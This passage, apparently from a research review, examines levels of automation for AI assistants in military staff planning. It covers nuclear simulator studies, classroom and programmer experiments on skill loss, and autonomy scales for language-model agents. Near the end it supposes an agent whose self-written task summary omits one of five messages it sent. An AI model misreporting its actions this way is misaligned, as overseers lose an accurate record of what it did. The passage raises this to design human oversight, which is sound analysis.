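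Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from nuclear power. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists a series of simulator studies that began in 1997. One experiment on automated procedures became their direct test of the lumberjack effect. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reports that licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, a complete working copy of a plant's control room.

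Eight three-person crews each worked at four degrees of automation, from paper-like manual procedures to a computer system that carried out most of the steps. During a routine test of 16 pilot valves, one failed and left a pressure relief valve stuck open. Later disturbances made the fault urgent, and the crew had to close another valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. After each scenario, operators rated how important process parameters had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of plant experts.

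The operators agreed with the experts more often as the degree of automation rose. Jamieson and Skraaning interpreted this as better situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the stuck valve, and concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

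Wickens and colleagues do not accept this as a proper test, mainly because the valve failed while the procedure system, which was supposed to create the dependence, kept working as designed. A working aid that helps people handle faults may well make them better at handling faults.

Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of situation awareness, because an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference, and the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the fault. The operators also reported more trouble staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation, a statistically reliable trend that Wickens and colleagues think deserved more weight.

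Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They accepted that the small number of crews might have weakened their original test, added data from two more scenarios, and again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This largely answers the objection about sample size, but the crews were still responding to a broken valve, which is different from the failure of an assistant.

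*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions of failure that are too narrow or too broad limit what models of human performance can explain. One of its cases is Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after a faulty altimeter reading caused the autothrottle to reduce the engines to idle too early. The autothrottle worked as designed for an aircraft about to touch down, but the aircraft was still in the air, and it hardly mattered to the crew which component an engineer would later call faulty.

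The river-crossing answer is similar because it went wrong without any malfunction. A definition of failure that covers only broken components would exclude it, so Jamieson and Skraaning seem right that researchers should test more kinds of failure than a sudden stop. Their own experiment still doesn't cover the river case, because when the valve stuck, the procedure system could not go on to the next step and the crew could see that it had stopped, whereas the assistant at the river went on to write an order.

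Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they leave open whether the effect applies there. They add that aviation accident reports often point to the same causes. Those reports show that experienced crews can lose track of what automation is doing, but not how often this happens, because they don't cover flights on which the crew noticed in time to avoid an accident.

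On balance, the nuclear experiment is a good reason not to treat the lumberjack effect as a law. It isn't strong enough to overturn the experiments on wrong advice, because one of those experiments used professional pilots and the nuclear crews never received wrong advice from their procedure system.

### Breakdowns and plausible wrong answers

The meta-analysis counted a case as a return to manual work only if the automation had broken down completely. Staffs can expect breakdowns too, because an enemy can jam communications or cut off a server. A staff that has planned with an assistant for months may have to write the next order without it.

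The effect of a breakdown probably depends on how much time the staff has to recover. An officer who hasn't read the 40 reports can read them in about 40 minutes and understand most of the situation, but a pilot who loses the autothrottle shortly before landing doesn't have time to catch up. Laboratory tests that measure performance immediately after a breakdown may therefore exaggerate the danger for a planner with a free morning. They may also understate the danger of lost skill. A student who has used an aid for an afternoon has had little time to forget how to work without it, but a planner who has let an assistant calculate march times for a year may have forgotten a lot.

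An assistant more often fails by giving a plausible wrong answer than by breaking down. The officer could often do the work but doesn't know that it needs doing, whereas after a breakdown everybody knows that the automation has stopped, and the difficulty is doing the work without it.

Onnasch and colleagues did include some errors of this kind, but as signs of poor situation awareness. They counted cases where participants followed wrong advice without noticing, or missed a problem because the automation had not alerted them. They combined these errors with direct measures, such as questions about the state of the system. The evidence closest to the river case is therefore part of the −.294, the result that barely reached significance, and that average doesn't show how often people followed bad advice.

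The experiments on wrong advice are a better guide, but even there the advice was easier to check than in the river example. Participants in the targeting task could compare the aid's advice with the units on their screens, while the officer at the river has only cited reports that support the answer. An information aid helps people resist a wrong recommendation only if the information is sound and reasonably complete.

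This limits how much a staff is protected by restricting its assistant to analysis and leaving action selection to people. A brigade could let its assistant write assessments but not recommend actions. If an assessment wrongly named the north bridge as the likely crossing, the planner would still send the company there, without any recommendation from the assistant. The error would have arisen at information acquisition, before the point where the meta-analysis found the greatest harm.

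The size of the trade-off matters as well as its direction. Suppose a recommendation saves a staff 30 minutes compared with an assessment alone, and that 5 per cent of recommendations contain an error that nobody catches. Let x be the extra minutes lost to such an error, compared with working from an assessment. Recommendations save time on average if 0.95 × 30 is greater than 0.05 × x, which means x must be below 570 minutes, or nine and a half hours. A badly laid out timeline would waste less time than that, but an anti-tank company at the wrong end of the river would waste far more and do harm beyond the lost time.

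A staff can't get any of the numbers in this calculation from a correlation between ranks. It would have to measure the time saved and the share of errors missed on its own work, and the answer would probably differ between formatting an order and choosing where to fight.

According to NASA's slides, transparency, which helps users understand what the automation is doing, can reduce the problems of a higher degree of automation. Onnasch and colleagues checked whether display quality changed the trade-off in their 18 experiments and found no sign that it did. They were reluctant to conclude that good displays don't help, because they had too few experiments to detect a difference. For a staff assistant, much would depend on what the display shows. For example, a clear account of how the model got from 12 reports to the north bridge would not reveal the fording equipment.

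### Trained students and untrained officers

Pak and colleagues raise a different doubt about whether the findings transfer. They write that researchers have established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators working in bounded domains, while generative AI gives untrained people complete answers on any subject. They consider it an open question whether the effect will persist, grow stronger or change into something else. Ericka Rovira, who led the 2007 targeting experiment, is a co-author.

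In a typical automation experiment, people watched for a known set of faults or chose among a fixed set of targets, and the researchers knew the right answer. A staff officer can ask an assistant about bridges, fuel, local politics and the wording of an award citation within the same hour, and may learn only days later, if at all, whether an answer was right. This makes it hard to learn when to distrust the assistant.

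"Trained operators" fits the evidence less well. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students doing tasks that, according to Jamieson and Skraaning, people can learn in a few hours. The students had been taught the task and had practised it, but they did not have the years of experience or the licence that an air traffic controller has.

Jamieson and Skraaning want evidence from experts doing their own jobs, while Pak and colleagues want it from people untrained on the system, working on whatever they like. A staff officer belongs partly to both groups. A major may have fifteen years of experience planning operations but only a few hours with the assistant, the reverse of a student who has practised with the aid but never planned anything.

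Experience could help the major notice that a plan ignores the southern bank. The student has a different advantage. The aids in these experiments did one narrow job in much the same way throughout, so participants could learn roughly how often to expect an error. A language-model assistant may be excellent at extracting tasks from a long order but poor at working out how long a convoy will take, and an officer who has seen only the extraction could easily trust its convoy estimate.

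The proposed explanation for the effect is that people understand a situation better when they have worked out the response themselves. If that is right, it shouldn't depend much on training and should apply to majors reading text as well as to students watching radar screens, so it is reasonable to expect the effect to persist in some form. Its size is much harder to guess, because an experienced officer may know the ground well enough to do without the reports, or may be so busy that the assistant's answer is the only thing anyone reads.

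## Experiments that vary how much of the task the language model does

The aids in the older experiments each did one fixed job. A language model can give hints to one group and finished answers to another through the same chat window, and researchers can then remove it and test how well people work alone. Most experiments of this kind since 2023 have studied students, because schools already test unaided work.

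### Hints and full answers in a high school

The experiment closest to a return-to-manual test took place in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran four 90-minute sessions with nearly a thousand students, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

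The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints but never the whole answer.

| Condition | Practice score, compared with textbooks only | Unaided exam score, compared with textbooks only |
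|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (full answers on request) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The 17 per cent drop is modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. For GPT Tutor, the published standard error is consistent with anything from a 9 per cent loss to a 7 per cent gain.

A student who asks GPT Base for the answer gets a single solution, which is level 4 on the Sheridan-Verplank scale and counts as automating decision selection. GPT Tutor mostly automates information analysis. The exam results therefore fit the older prediction that people do worse after automation fails if it had been choosing for them. The practice results don't fit, because students scored higher with the less automated tool.

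Accuracy probably explains the gap in practice scores between GPT Tutor and GPT Base. GPT Tutor's prompt contained the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, while GPT Base had only the problem and answered correctly 51 per cent of the time. Because the tools differed in reliability as well as in level of automation, this comparison can't show that the hints caused the gap.

GPT Base's mistakes might also explain the poor exam results. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests this using the practice problem matched to each exam problem. If wrong answers had misled the students, their scores should have dropped most on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base often got wrong. This pattern was weak for arithmetic errors and did not reliably appear for logical errors, which were far more common. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse mainly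 because they used the tool as a crutch. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

The comparison with a staff is limited because the exam paper contained everything a student needed, so the exam measured skill but not situation awareness. An officer whose assistant stops working at 07:00 may have lost some skill and also hasn't read the 40 reports. The students were also still learning the material, while an experienced planner already knows how to plan. The result probably applies best to a young officer who has never written an order without an assistant.

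### Other classroom results

*Beyond Access* (2026) made a similar comparison in an undergraduate statistics course. One group had no language model, one had unrestricted access, and one had a model that guided them. Practice scores did not differ significantly. On the last of three quizzes taken without help, the guided group scored 23 points more than the group with no model (Hedges' g, the gap in standard deviations, was 0.95) and 16 points more than the unrestricted group (g = 0.73). Only the gap between the guided group and the group with no model was statistically significant. On the final exam, neither gap was significant.

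These results support having the model give guidance, but they don't replicate the harm from full answers. Subtracting one gap from the other puts the unrestricted group about 7 points ahead of the group with no model on that quiz, and level with it on the exam. The confidence intervals are so wide that the study could have missed an effect as small as the one in Turkey.

Complete solutions can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group improved by 17 per cent and the group without help by about 2 per cent. The help included worked solutions, which are as high a level of automation as anything GPT Base produced. Perhaps people study worked solutions that are part of a lesson but copy those they request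 in order to finish a problem.

Hints are rare outside experiments. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that a general-purpose assistant with no teaching instructions overwhelmingly explained or solved problems outright. Prior achievement and behaviour in the chat explained some of the variation in exam scores, and how much the assistant guided a student instead explained only 1 or 2 percentage points more. This correlation comes from one setting with few low-help answers, but it is a reason not to expect too much from hints alone.

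### The help people choose to ask for

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the kind of help that researchers assign from the share of the thinking that the person does. The two can differ, because one student may click through hints without thinking while another checks every line of a full answer. Levels of automation describe the assigned help. Fan reviews three experiments that randomised the kind of help, including the Turkish one, but none that randomised the share of the thinking.

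In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the solution to each fraction problem in advance, so participants could get an accurate answer by typing one word. In their second experiment, 585 American adults solved 3 easy problems alone, then 11 problems of rising difficulty with or without the assistant, then 3 more alone. People who had worked with the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems, and the others solved 77 per cent, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Their first experiment found a larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but Liu and colleagues warn that their rules for excluding participants may have inflated it.

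Afterwards, the participants with the assistant reported how they had used it:

| Main use of the assistant | Share of the group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% |

People chose their own row of the table, so its similarity to the Turkish result, in which answers did harm and hints did none, may reflect differences between the people rather than the help they got. Like the control group, those in the last row had no help, but they solved 89 per cent of the problems and the control group only 77. With 37 people in the row, chance is an unlikely explanation. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the three easy problems had shown no significant difference between the groups. The same could be true of those who asked for hints.

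In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the help may not have caused the difference.

Fan's review describes a proctored experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The review also covers a study by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had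 studied without one.

Users of a staff assistant also choose how much of the work to leave to it. Even if a brigade limits the assistant to analysis, a planner can copy its assessment into the order without reading it. These experiments don't show that the limit would make the planner think through the problem.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied experienced programmers, who resemble staff officers more closely than schoolchildren do. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly, more than half of whom had seven or more years of coding experience. The participants had to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

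The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, Tamkin's employer. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and it was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant made more errors during the tasks and fixed them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to it.

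If the same holds for planning, using an assistant puts at risk the skill an officer needs to check its drafts. The programmers are also reasonably comparable to a major with fifteen years' service who arrives in an unfamiliar theatre. Those without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience, so long experience did not protect those who used it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six patterns of use.

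| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant find errors or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
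| Had the assistant write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The top and bottom rows have the same level and stage because the assistant wrote the program in both, yet one group scored 39 per cent and the other 86 per cent. The programmers in the third row wrote more of the program themselves than those in the top row, but scored lowest of all. Each row has only two to seven people, who chose their own approach, so the table can only suggest what to test next. One idea to test is that the questions someone asks about a finished product may matter more than who produced it. In the river example, the officer who receives the draft order might ask why it ignores the southern bank.

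An experiment with programmers gives some support to the benefit half of the older prediction. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes the experiment, in which Weber and colleagues had 24 people do one task with GitHub Copilot, one with a chat assistant based on GPT-3 and one with web search. Participants completed more requirements per minute with either kind of AI than with web search. They took no unaided test afterwards.

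### Aids that withhold the recommendation

School exams and coding quizzes measure what people learned. A staff also needs to know how well people decide while using the assistant, and whether they decide better when it does not show its recommendation.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for investors, both based on GPT-4o. RecommendAI proposed trades when the user pressed a button. ExtendAI required the user to write a plan with reasons, then returned it with comments on its gaps, mostly without proposing funds to buy. The 21 participants, most of whom had invested in such funds before, revised a simulated portfolio once with each assistant, in random order.

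People using RecommendAI took 8.6 minutes on average and opened the details of 13 of the 31 available funds. With ExtendAI they took 17.5 minutes and opened 20. Of the trades made with RecommendAI, 45 per cent came straight from its list, while 23 per cent of those made with ExtendAI were not in the user's written plan. More people felt confident in their decisions with RecommendAI (86 per cent, against 67), and more said that it had given them new insights. The portfolios hardly differed. ExtendAI led to a slightly better spread across countries and RecommendAI to a slightly better spread across sectors, but these differences were much smaller than the variation between individuals.

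RecommendAI is at level 4. ExtendAI has no obvious place on the Sheridan-Verplank scale, because it criticises a choice the human has already made, and every level above the first begins with the computer's own alternatives. It can count as information analysis in the four-stage model. On that reading, the time saved fits the prediction for routine work. Reicherts and colleagues did not plant bad advice, so they did not test what happens when the assistant fails. They also report averages without significance tests.

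The number of funds the investors opened is the most important figure for a staff, because it corresponds to how many of the 40 reports the officer reads. The number of funds opened fell by a third when the assistant made the recommendation.

A related design shows evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the user. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, calls this "evaluative AI". In a web experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared a hypothesis-driven aid with one that gives recommendations. Their abstract describes the aids only as AI, so the aids may not have used a language model. Performance was identical, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before they decided, which changed the kind of errors they made. Experts were as prone to this as novices.

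An invented example shows how that can happen. Two groups judge 200 possible crossing sites, and the enemy will use half of them. The first group correctly names 80 of the real crossings and wrongly names 20 other sites. The second names 90 real crossings and 30 others. Both groups are right about 160 of the 200 sites, but the second names a site on weaker evidence. A brigade that compared only accuracy would see no difference, though it might run out of anti-tank companies sooner with the second group, which names more sites.

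The recommendation changed people's judgement, as expected from the older work on analysis and selection, but neither half of the predicted trade-off appeared in their overall performance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave every participant a model's recommendation and varied the analysis shown with it. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. Depending on the condition, they saw the model's answer alone or with an explanation written by a language model, an explanation by an expert, or the probability the model gave to each answer.

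People who saw the language model's explanation got 72.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer. They also did best on the questions the model got wrong, though they still answered only 47.5 per cent of those correctly. This contradicts the expectation that a higher degree of automation makes people do worse when the automation fails, since an explanation adds automation at the analysis stage.

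An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader, unlike the officer at the river, can check a bad explanation against the text and see where it goes wrong. Listing sources may also help. *Show me the evidence* cites a question-answering study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources.

The closest evidence on staged support for professional planners comes from aviation. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Reicherts and colleagues, pilots had to choose an airport. One aid recommended an airport. Another continuously displayed relevant information and highlighted constraints at nearby airports, without choosing one. The pilots accepted the continuous support more readily and over-relied on it less often. Combining the two aids led to faster decisions. These results fit the older findings about status and recommendation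 displays quite well. Reicherts and colleagues list the study under AI aids in general, not under those that use language models.

### Which work experts prefer to hand over

*Augmenting Expert Cognition in the Age of Generative AI* (Siu and Fok, 2025) draws on two studies of people who work with large collections of documents: a usability test of a system that searches business documents and puts extracts into a table, and interviews with researchers who write survey articles. In both, the experts were glad to hand over screening, extraction and other searching, which they found tedious, but they wanted to keep synthesis and interpretation for themselves.

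This is evidence of what experts prefer, but little evidence of how well they perform with that division of work. The usability test measured performance, but it compared working with the system to working without it. Participants finished 16 per cent faster with the system, with no significant difference in accuracy. They often used several of the system's functions on the same question to cross-check the results. When results conflicted or seemed doubtful, most participants checked them by hand, and few finished without opening a document.

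The preference matches the advice to keep people involved in choosing actions, but it also delegates the search, which is the step that failed at the river. An intelligence officer who delegates the search and writes the assessment by hand would still base it on 12 reports, and might trust it more because it is their own writing. Siu and Fok's experts had done years of tedious reading before they could delegate it. Siu and Fok worry that novices may need that reading too, to build up an understanding of the material.

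### How far this reaches a military staff

None of these experiments gave a military staff two versions of an assistant that differed only in level or stage of automation. The Command and General Staff College changed the size of the staff along with the tools, and the brigade that tried CamoGPT compared machine-generated plans with human ones.

The closest evidence suggests that junior planners who always receive finished work will probably learn less from it, and that planners who receive a recommendation will probably look at less of the material behind it. The evidence doesn't show how often officers would miss a retrieval error, because participants in the experiments on unaided work and wrong advice had the material they needed in front of them and never had to notice that something was missing.

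A simple experiment could test this by giving officers the same 40 reports through one of two displays, the map with 12 reports marked or the list of 5. The researchers would count how many officers find the fording equipment before they sign the order. If 30 per cent found it with the list and 50 per cent with the map, about 90 officers per display would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would need 180 different officers, because anyone who has missed a hidden ford once will look for it the second time.

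## Assistants that can act, and the autonomy scales written for them

In an experiment like that one, a wrong order does no harm until an officer signs it. An assistant that can send messages, direct sensors or file orders might not need the signature. Levels 5 to 10 of the Sheridan-Verplank scale, which don't apply to an assistant that only writes text, distinguish between designs for assistants that can act. The Department of War's count of agents on GenAI.mil doesn't show how many can act outside the conversation.

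### Three permissions at the river

Suppose the brigade connects its assistant to the system that distributes orders. At 06:00 the assistant finishes the order that sends the anti-tank company to the north bridge. The operations officer is in a briefing until 06:40. What happens next depends on the permission the brigade has given the assistant:

- **Send on approval (level 5).** The order waits until the officer comes back and approves it.
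- **Send unless vetoed within ten minutes (level 6).** A warning appears on the officer's screen at 06:00. Nobody reads it, and the order goes out at 06:10.
- **Send and report (level 7).** The order goes out at 06:00. The officer reads the report at 06:40, when the company is already on the road.

The order is equally wrong in all three cases, but if the officer doesn't respond, it is held under approval and sent under a veto. Suppose 10 per cent of orders are wrong, the officer is free to look within ten minutes 60 per cent of the time, and the officer catches half of the wrong orders they look at. With approval, 5 per cent of all orders go out wrong, and 40 per cent of orders have to wait. With the veto, 7 per cent go out wrong, because the officer catches only 30 per cent of the errors (0.6 × 0.5). With send and report, all 10 per cent go out wrong, though the officer may be able to call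 some companies back.

At levels 8 and 9, the officer may never hear of the order. Level 8 only requires a log that the officer can open. At level 9 the computer decides whether to tell anyone, and in 1978 a programmer would have had to write a rule for that decision. A language-model agent can reach level 9 by accident if it writes its own summary at the end of a task, because the model selects what to include and might send five messages but mention only four. To keep such an agent at level 7, ordinary software has to write the report from the record of what the agent did.

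An agent can also have different permissions for different actions. The brigade might let the assistant direct a drone without approval because a drone only collects information. A flight over the south bank could reveal the fording equipment. But if the assistant has predicted that the enemy will be at the north bridge, it will probably send the drone north, leaving one fewer to search the south. In the four-stage model, directing the drone is an action that serves information acquisition, so an error in the analysis can determine what the staff sees next.

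### Scales that rank the agent's work

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the autonomy scales written for language-model systems. It separates scales that rank how much of the work an agent can do from those that rank the role of the agent or its user. Most of these scales number their levels similarly, but the same number can mean quite different things from one scale to another.

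*Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its scale for data agents on SAE's levels of driving automation. Data agents are language-model systems that manage, prepare and analyse data. At L0, people do everything. An L1 agent answers prompts, and people check and carry out its suggestions. An L2 agent can use tools and react to the results, within a workflow that people have designed. An L3 agent designs the workflow itself under human supervision, an L4 agent finds its own problems to work on without supervision, and an L5 agent would invent new methods.

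Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, give the longer account of the scale. They split the work into orchestration, π, which turns a task into a series of steps, and execution, ε, which carries the steps out:

π(T, D, E) → P and ε(P, D, E) → O,

where T is the task, D the data, E the environment of databases and tools, P the series of steps and O the output. At L0 a person does both. At L2 the agent takes over parts of ε, and at L3 it takes over π as well. At the river, π would be the decision to search the reports, assess the enemy, choose a response and send the order. The scale therefore ranks who runs the work and who is accountable for it. It doesn't rank what the work leads to. Answering questions about documents and generating reports both appear at L1, so a reply that lists the reports on the river is in the same class as one that recommends an attack.

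*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* ranks laboratory systems by their authority to act. Above the advisory level, an L2 system can call software and databases but can't physically move anything. At L3, machine-written procedures control equipment while a human authorises key steps or deals with exceptions. An L4 system chooses and runs experiments within a predefined safe domain, and an L5 system also revises its plans and recovers from failures over a longer project. To earn a high level, a system has to demonstrate its authority to act, its use of feedback, its ability to recover and the constraints on it, because a convincing plan isn't enough.

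This ranking suits a laboratory better than a command post. An assistant that files an order is only L2 because it controls no equipment, while one that turns a drone's camera is L3, even though a whole company of soldiers moves on that order. The idea of a safe domain would still be useful to a staff. A brigade could let an agent direct drones only on the brigade's side of a river, a limit the Sheridan-Verplank levels don't include.

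*OS-MAP* ranks computer-using agents by how much they plan and adapt. An L1 agent carries out single clicks and keystrokes on instruction. An L2 agent plans a task under predictable conditions, an L3 agent copes with surprises, and an L4 agent coordinates a complex job across several applications. An L5 agent would start useful work unasked, but the benchmark has no L5 tasks yet. Even an L1 agent acts, so the scale has no level for an assistant that only gives advice. Filing the order would be L2 under predictable conditions and L3 if a pop-up window covered the send button, regardless of who had approved the order. An agent can hand control to a simulated human supervisor, for instance to log in, but the levels don't depend on whose consent the agent needs.

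### Scales that rank who decides

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) stays closest to the original ten levels. It describes a task along eight dimensions, one of which is decision-making authority. The scale for that dimension has ten levels of augmentation, for tasks where a human holds the right to decide, and ten mirrored levels of automation, for tasks where the AI holds it.

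An assistant that recommends one plan is at augmentation level 8. If it can send the order once the officer approves, it is at automation level 4. If it sends the order unless the officer vetoes it within ten minutes, it is at automation level 5, and if it sends the order and then reports having done so, it is at level 6. Each of these automation levels is numbered one lower than its equivalent on the Sheridan-Verplank scale, so a commander who hears "level 5" needs to know which scale the speaker means. Automation level 9, where the AI does not inform the human, is nicknamed WOPR, after the computer in the film *WarGames* that began launching weapons without telling anyone.

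The human side of the scale includes arrangements that the older Sheridan-Verplank scale leaves out, such as a human who decides but needs the AI's approval, or an AI that can veto the human's decision. For example, a brigade could have the assistant compare an officer's own order with all 40 reports and hold it if any report pointed to another crossing. This check could have caught the fording equipment, though armies may not want software to hold up orders.

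The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a shorter scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. A system with no action autonomy only recommends. With low autonomy it acts if a human approves, with medium autonomy it acts unless a human stops it, and with high autonomy it acts without human involvement. The three permissions at the river match these steps almost exactly, although reporting afterwards still involves a human slightly.

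### Scales that rank roles

Morris and colleagues, whose 2023 levels Lassiter and Bent summarise, rank the AI's role as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. A tool automates mundane sub-tasks under full human control. A consultant takes a substantive role, but only when a human calls on it. On this scale, listing reports and recommending an attack can belong to different levels, because finding reports is a sub-task and recommending an attack is substantive. But an assistant that files the order could still be a consultant, since the officer called on it, and the level doesn't show whether it needed approval.

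Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate every level with one agent, keeping its model, tools and request the same. At L1 the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At L2 the user and agent share the work, and the user can take over at any time. At L3 the agent leads and asks for the user's preferences. At L4 it asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. At L5 the user can only read the agent's log or switch the agent off.

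The example supports their main claim, that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may ask before every step. The river permissions fit this distinction well because the assistant has the same access to the order system in all three cases, and the only difference is how much it can do without the officer.

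The levels themselves fit less well. An L1 agent waits for the user's approval before taking an action it has proposed, and an L4 agent does the same before a consequential action. They differ in who did the planning, so the approval rule alone doesn't determine the level. The ten-minute veto has no level of its own. This could matter in practice because *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for rating risk and calls for more rigorous controls at higher ones. Two assessors who looked only at the approval rule could recommend very different controls for the same assistant.

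Some scales rank agents by qualities that have little to do with what they are permitted to do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) rates agents that send e-mail, run commands and manage files at L2 on Mirsky's L0–L5 scale. They don't reach L3 because they can't reliably recognise when to hand a task to a person. An agent that files orders without being asked could therefore get a low rating because it lacks the judgement that would make doing so safer.

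*Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) sets an agent's level by its weakest area, so an agent with Level 3 skills in experiments and Level 2 skills in reasoning is at Level 2. This is a reasonable way to avoid overstating an agent's abilities, but it could mislead a staff that read the level as a measure of risk, because a system with wide powers to act would get a lower level if it reasoned poorly. The levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) rise as users give less input and developers write less of the code. In *From Prompts to Context* (2026), the levels rise as the AI does more to shape the task. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) ties its five levels to ranges of the Sheridan-Verplank scale, which at least allows a comparison with older systems.

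### Whether the new scales classify better

The table applies the main scales to the river. The middle column compares a reply that lists reports with one that recommends a plan, both from an assistant without tools. The ratings are judgements, and another rater could dispute several of them.

| Scale | List of reports / one recommended plan | Approval / ten-minute veto / send and report |
|---|---|---|
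| Sheridan-Verplank | No level / 4 | 5 / 6 / 7 |
| Data agents, Luo and colleagues | L1 / L1 | L2 for all three |
| Laboratory agents | L1 / L1 | L2 for all three |
| *OS-MAP* | No level / no level | L2 for all three |
| Doshi and Moore | No level / augmentation 8 | Automation 4 / 5 / 6 |
| OECD | No action autonomy for both | Low / medium / high |
| Morris and colleagues | Tool / consultant | Consultant for all three |
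| Feng and colleagues | L1 / L1 | L1 or L4 / no clear level / L5 |

Raters would probably agree on most text-only replies under the data-agent scale, but their agreement would mean little because the scale puts nearly all such replies in L1. Suppose one rater labels all 100 replies L1, and another labels 95 of them L1 and 5 L2. Their observed agreement (p_o) is 0.95, but the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is also 0.95 (1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05), so kappa is 0. If both labeled every reply L1, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

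Retrieval could cause more serious disagreement. Luo and colleagues list retrieval modules among the tools of L2 agents, but Zhu and colleagues include systems with retrieval among the L1 agents they compare. The two works share several authors. A sensible rule might assign L1 to an assistant whose software searches once before the model starts, and L2 to one whose model decides when to search again. An officer who sees only the finished reply couldn't tell which kind of assistant wrote it.

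Raters would again have to name the function before choosing a level. In Feng and colleagues' L5 example, an agent turns one request into a full report without further help, so a staff assistant could get L5 for writing an assessment and L1 for moving the company. Raters could also disagree about human approval, which Doshi and Moore place on the side where the AI holds the right to decide. An operations officer who has to approve every order would reasonably say the decision is still theirs, which would put the assistant back at augmentation level 8.

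A level of automation is more stable when it is defined by an assistant's permissions than by its answers. If the order system accepts only signed orders, an extra clause in the prompt can't turn approval into a veto. A brigade could therefore specify "level 5 for orders, level 7 for drones", and a supplier could deliver that. The upper half of the Sheridan-Verplank scale seems to suit agents better than the lower half suits assistants that only write text.

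The newer scales improve on the old one mainly at the lowest levels. Morris and colleagues' scale has a class for a list of reports. The data-agent scale does too, but that class also covers recommendations. The old scale, its two-sided version and the OECD's four steps handle the three permissions better than the scales that rank an agent's skill or share of the work.

None of the eight distinguishes the display that maps all 40 reports from the one that shows only 5. The tensor comes closest with another of its dimensions, the audit requirement, which covers whether somebody has to check the output, the process behind it, or both. The order at the river needs both checks because its text doesn't show that reports are missing. But the audit requirement describes what a task needs, so a brigade would still have to find out whether the assistant's screen lets an officer make those checks.

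### Permitted and observed autonomy

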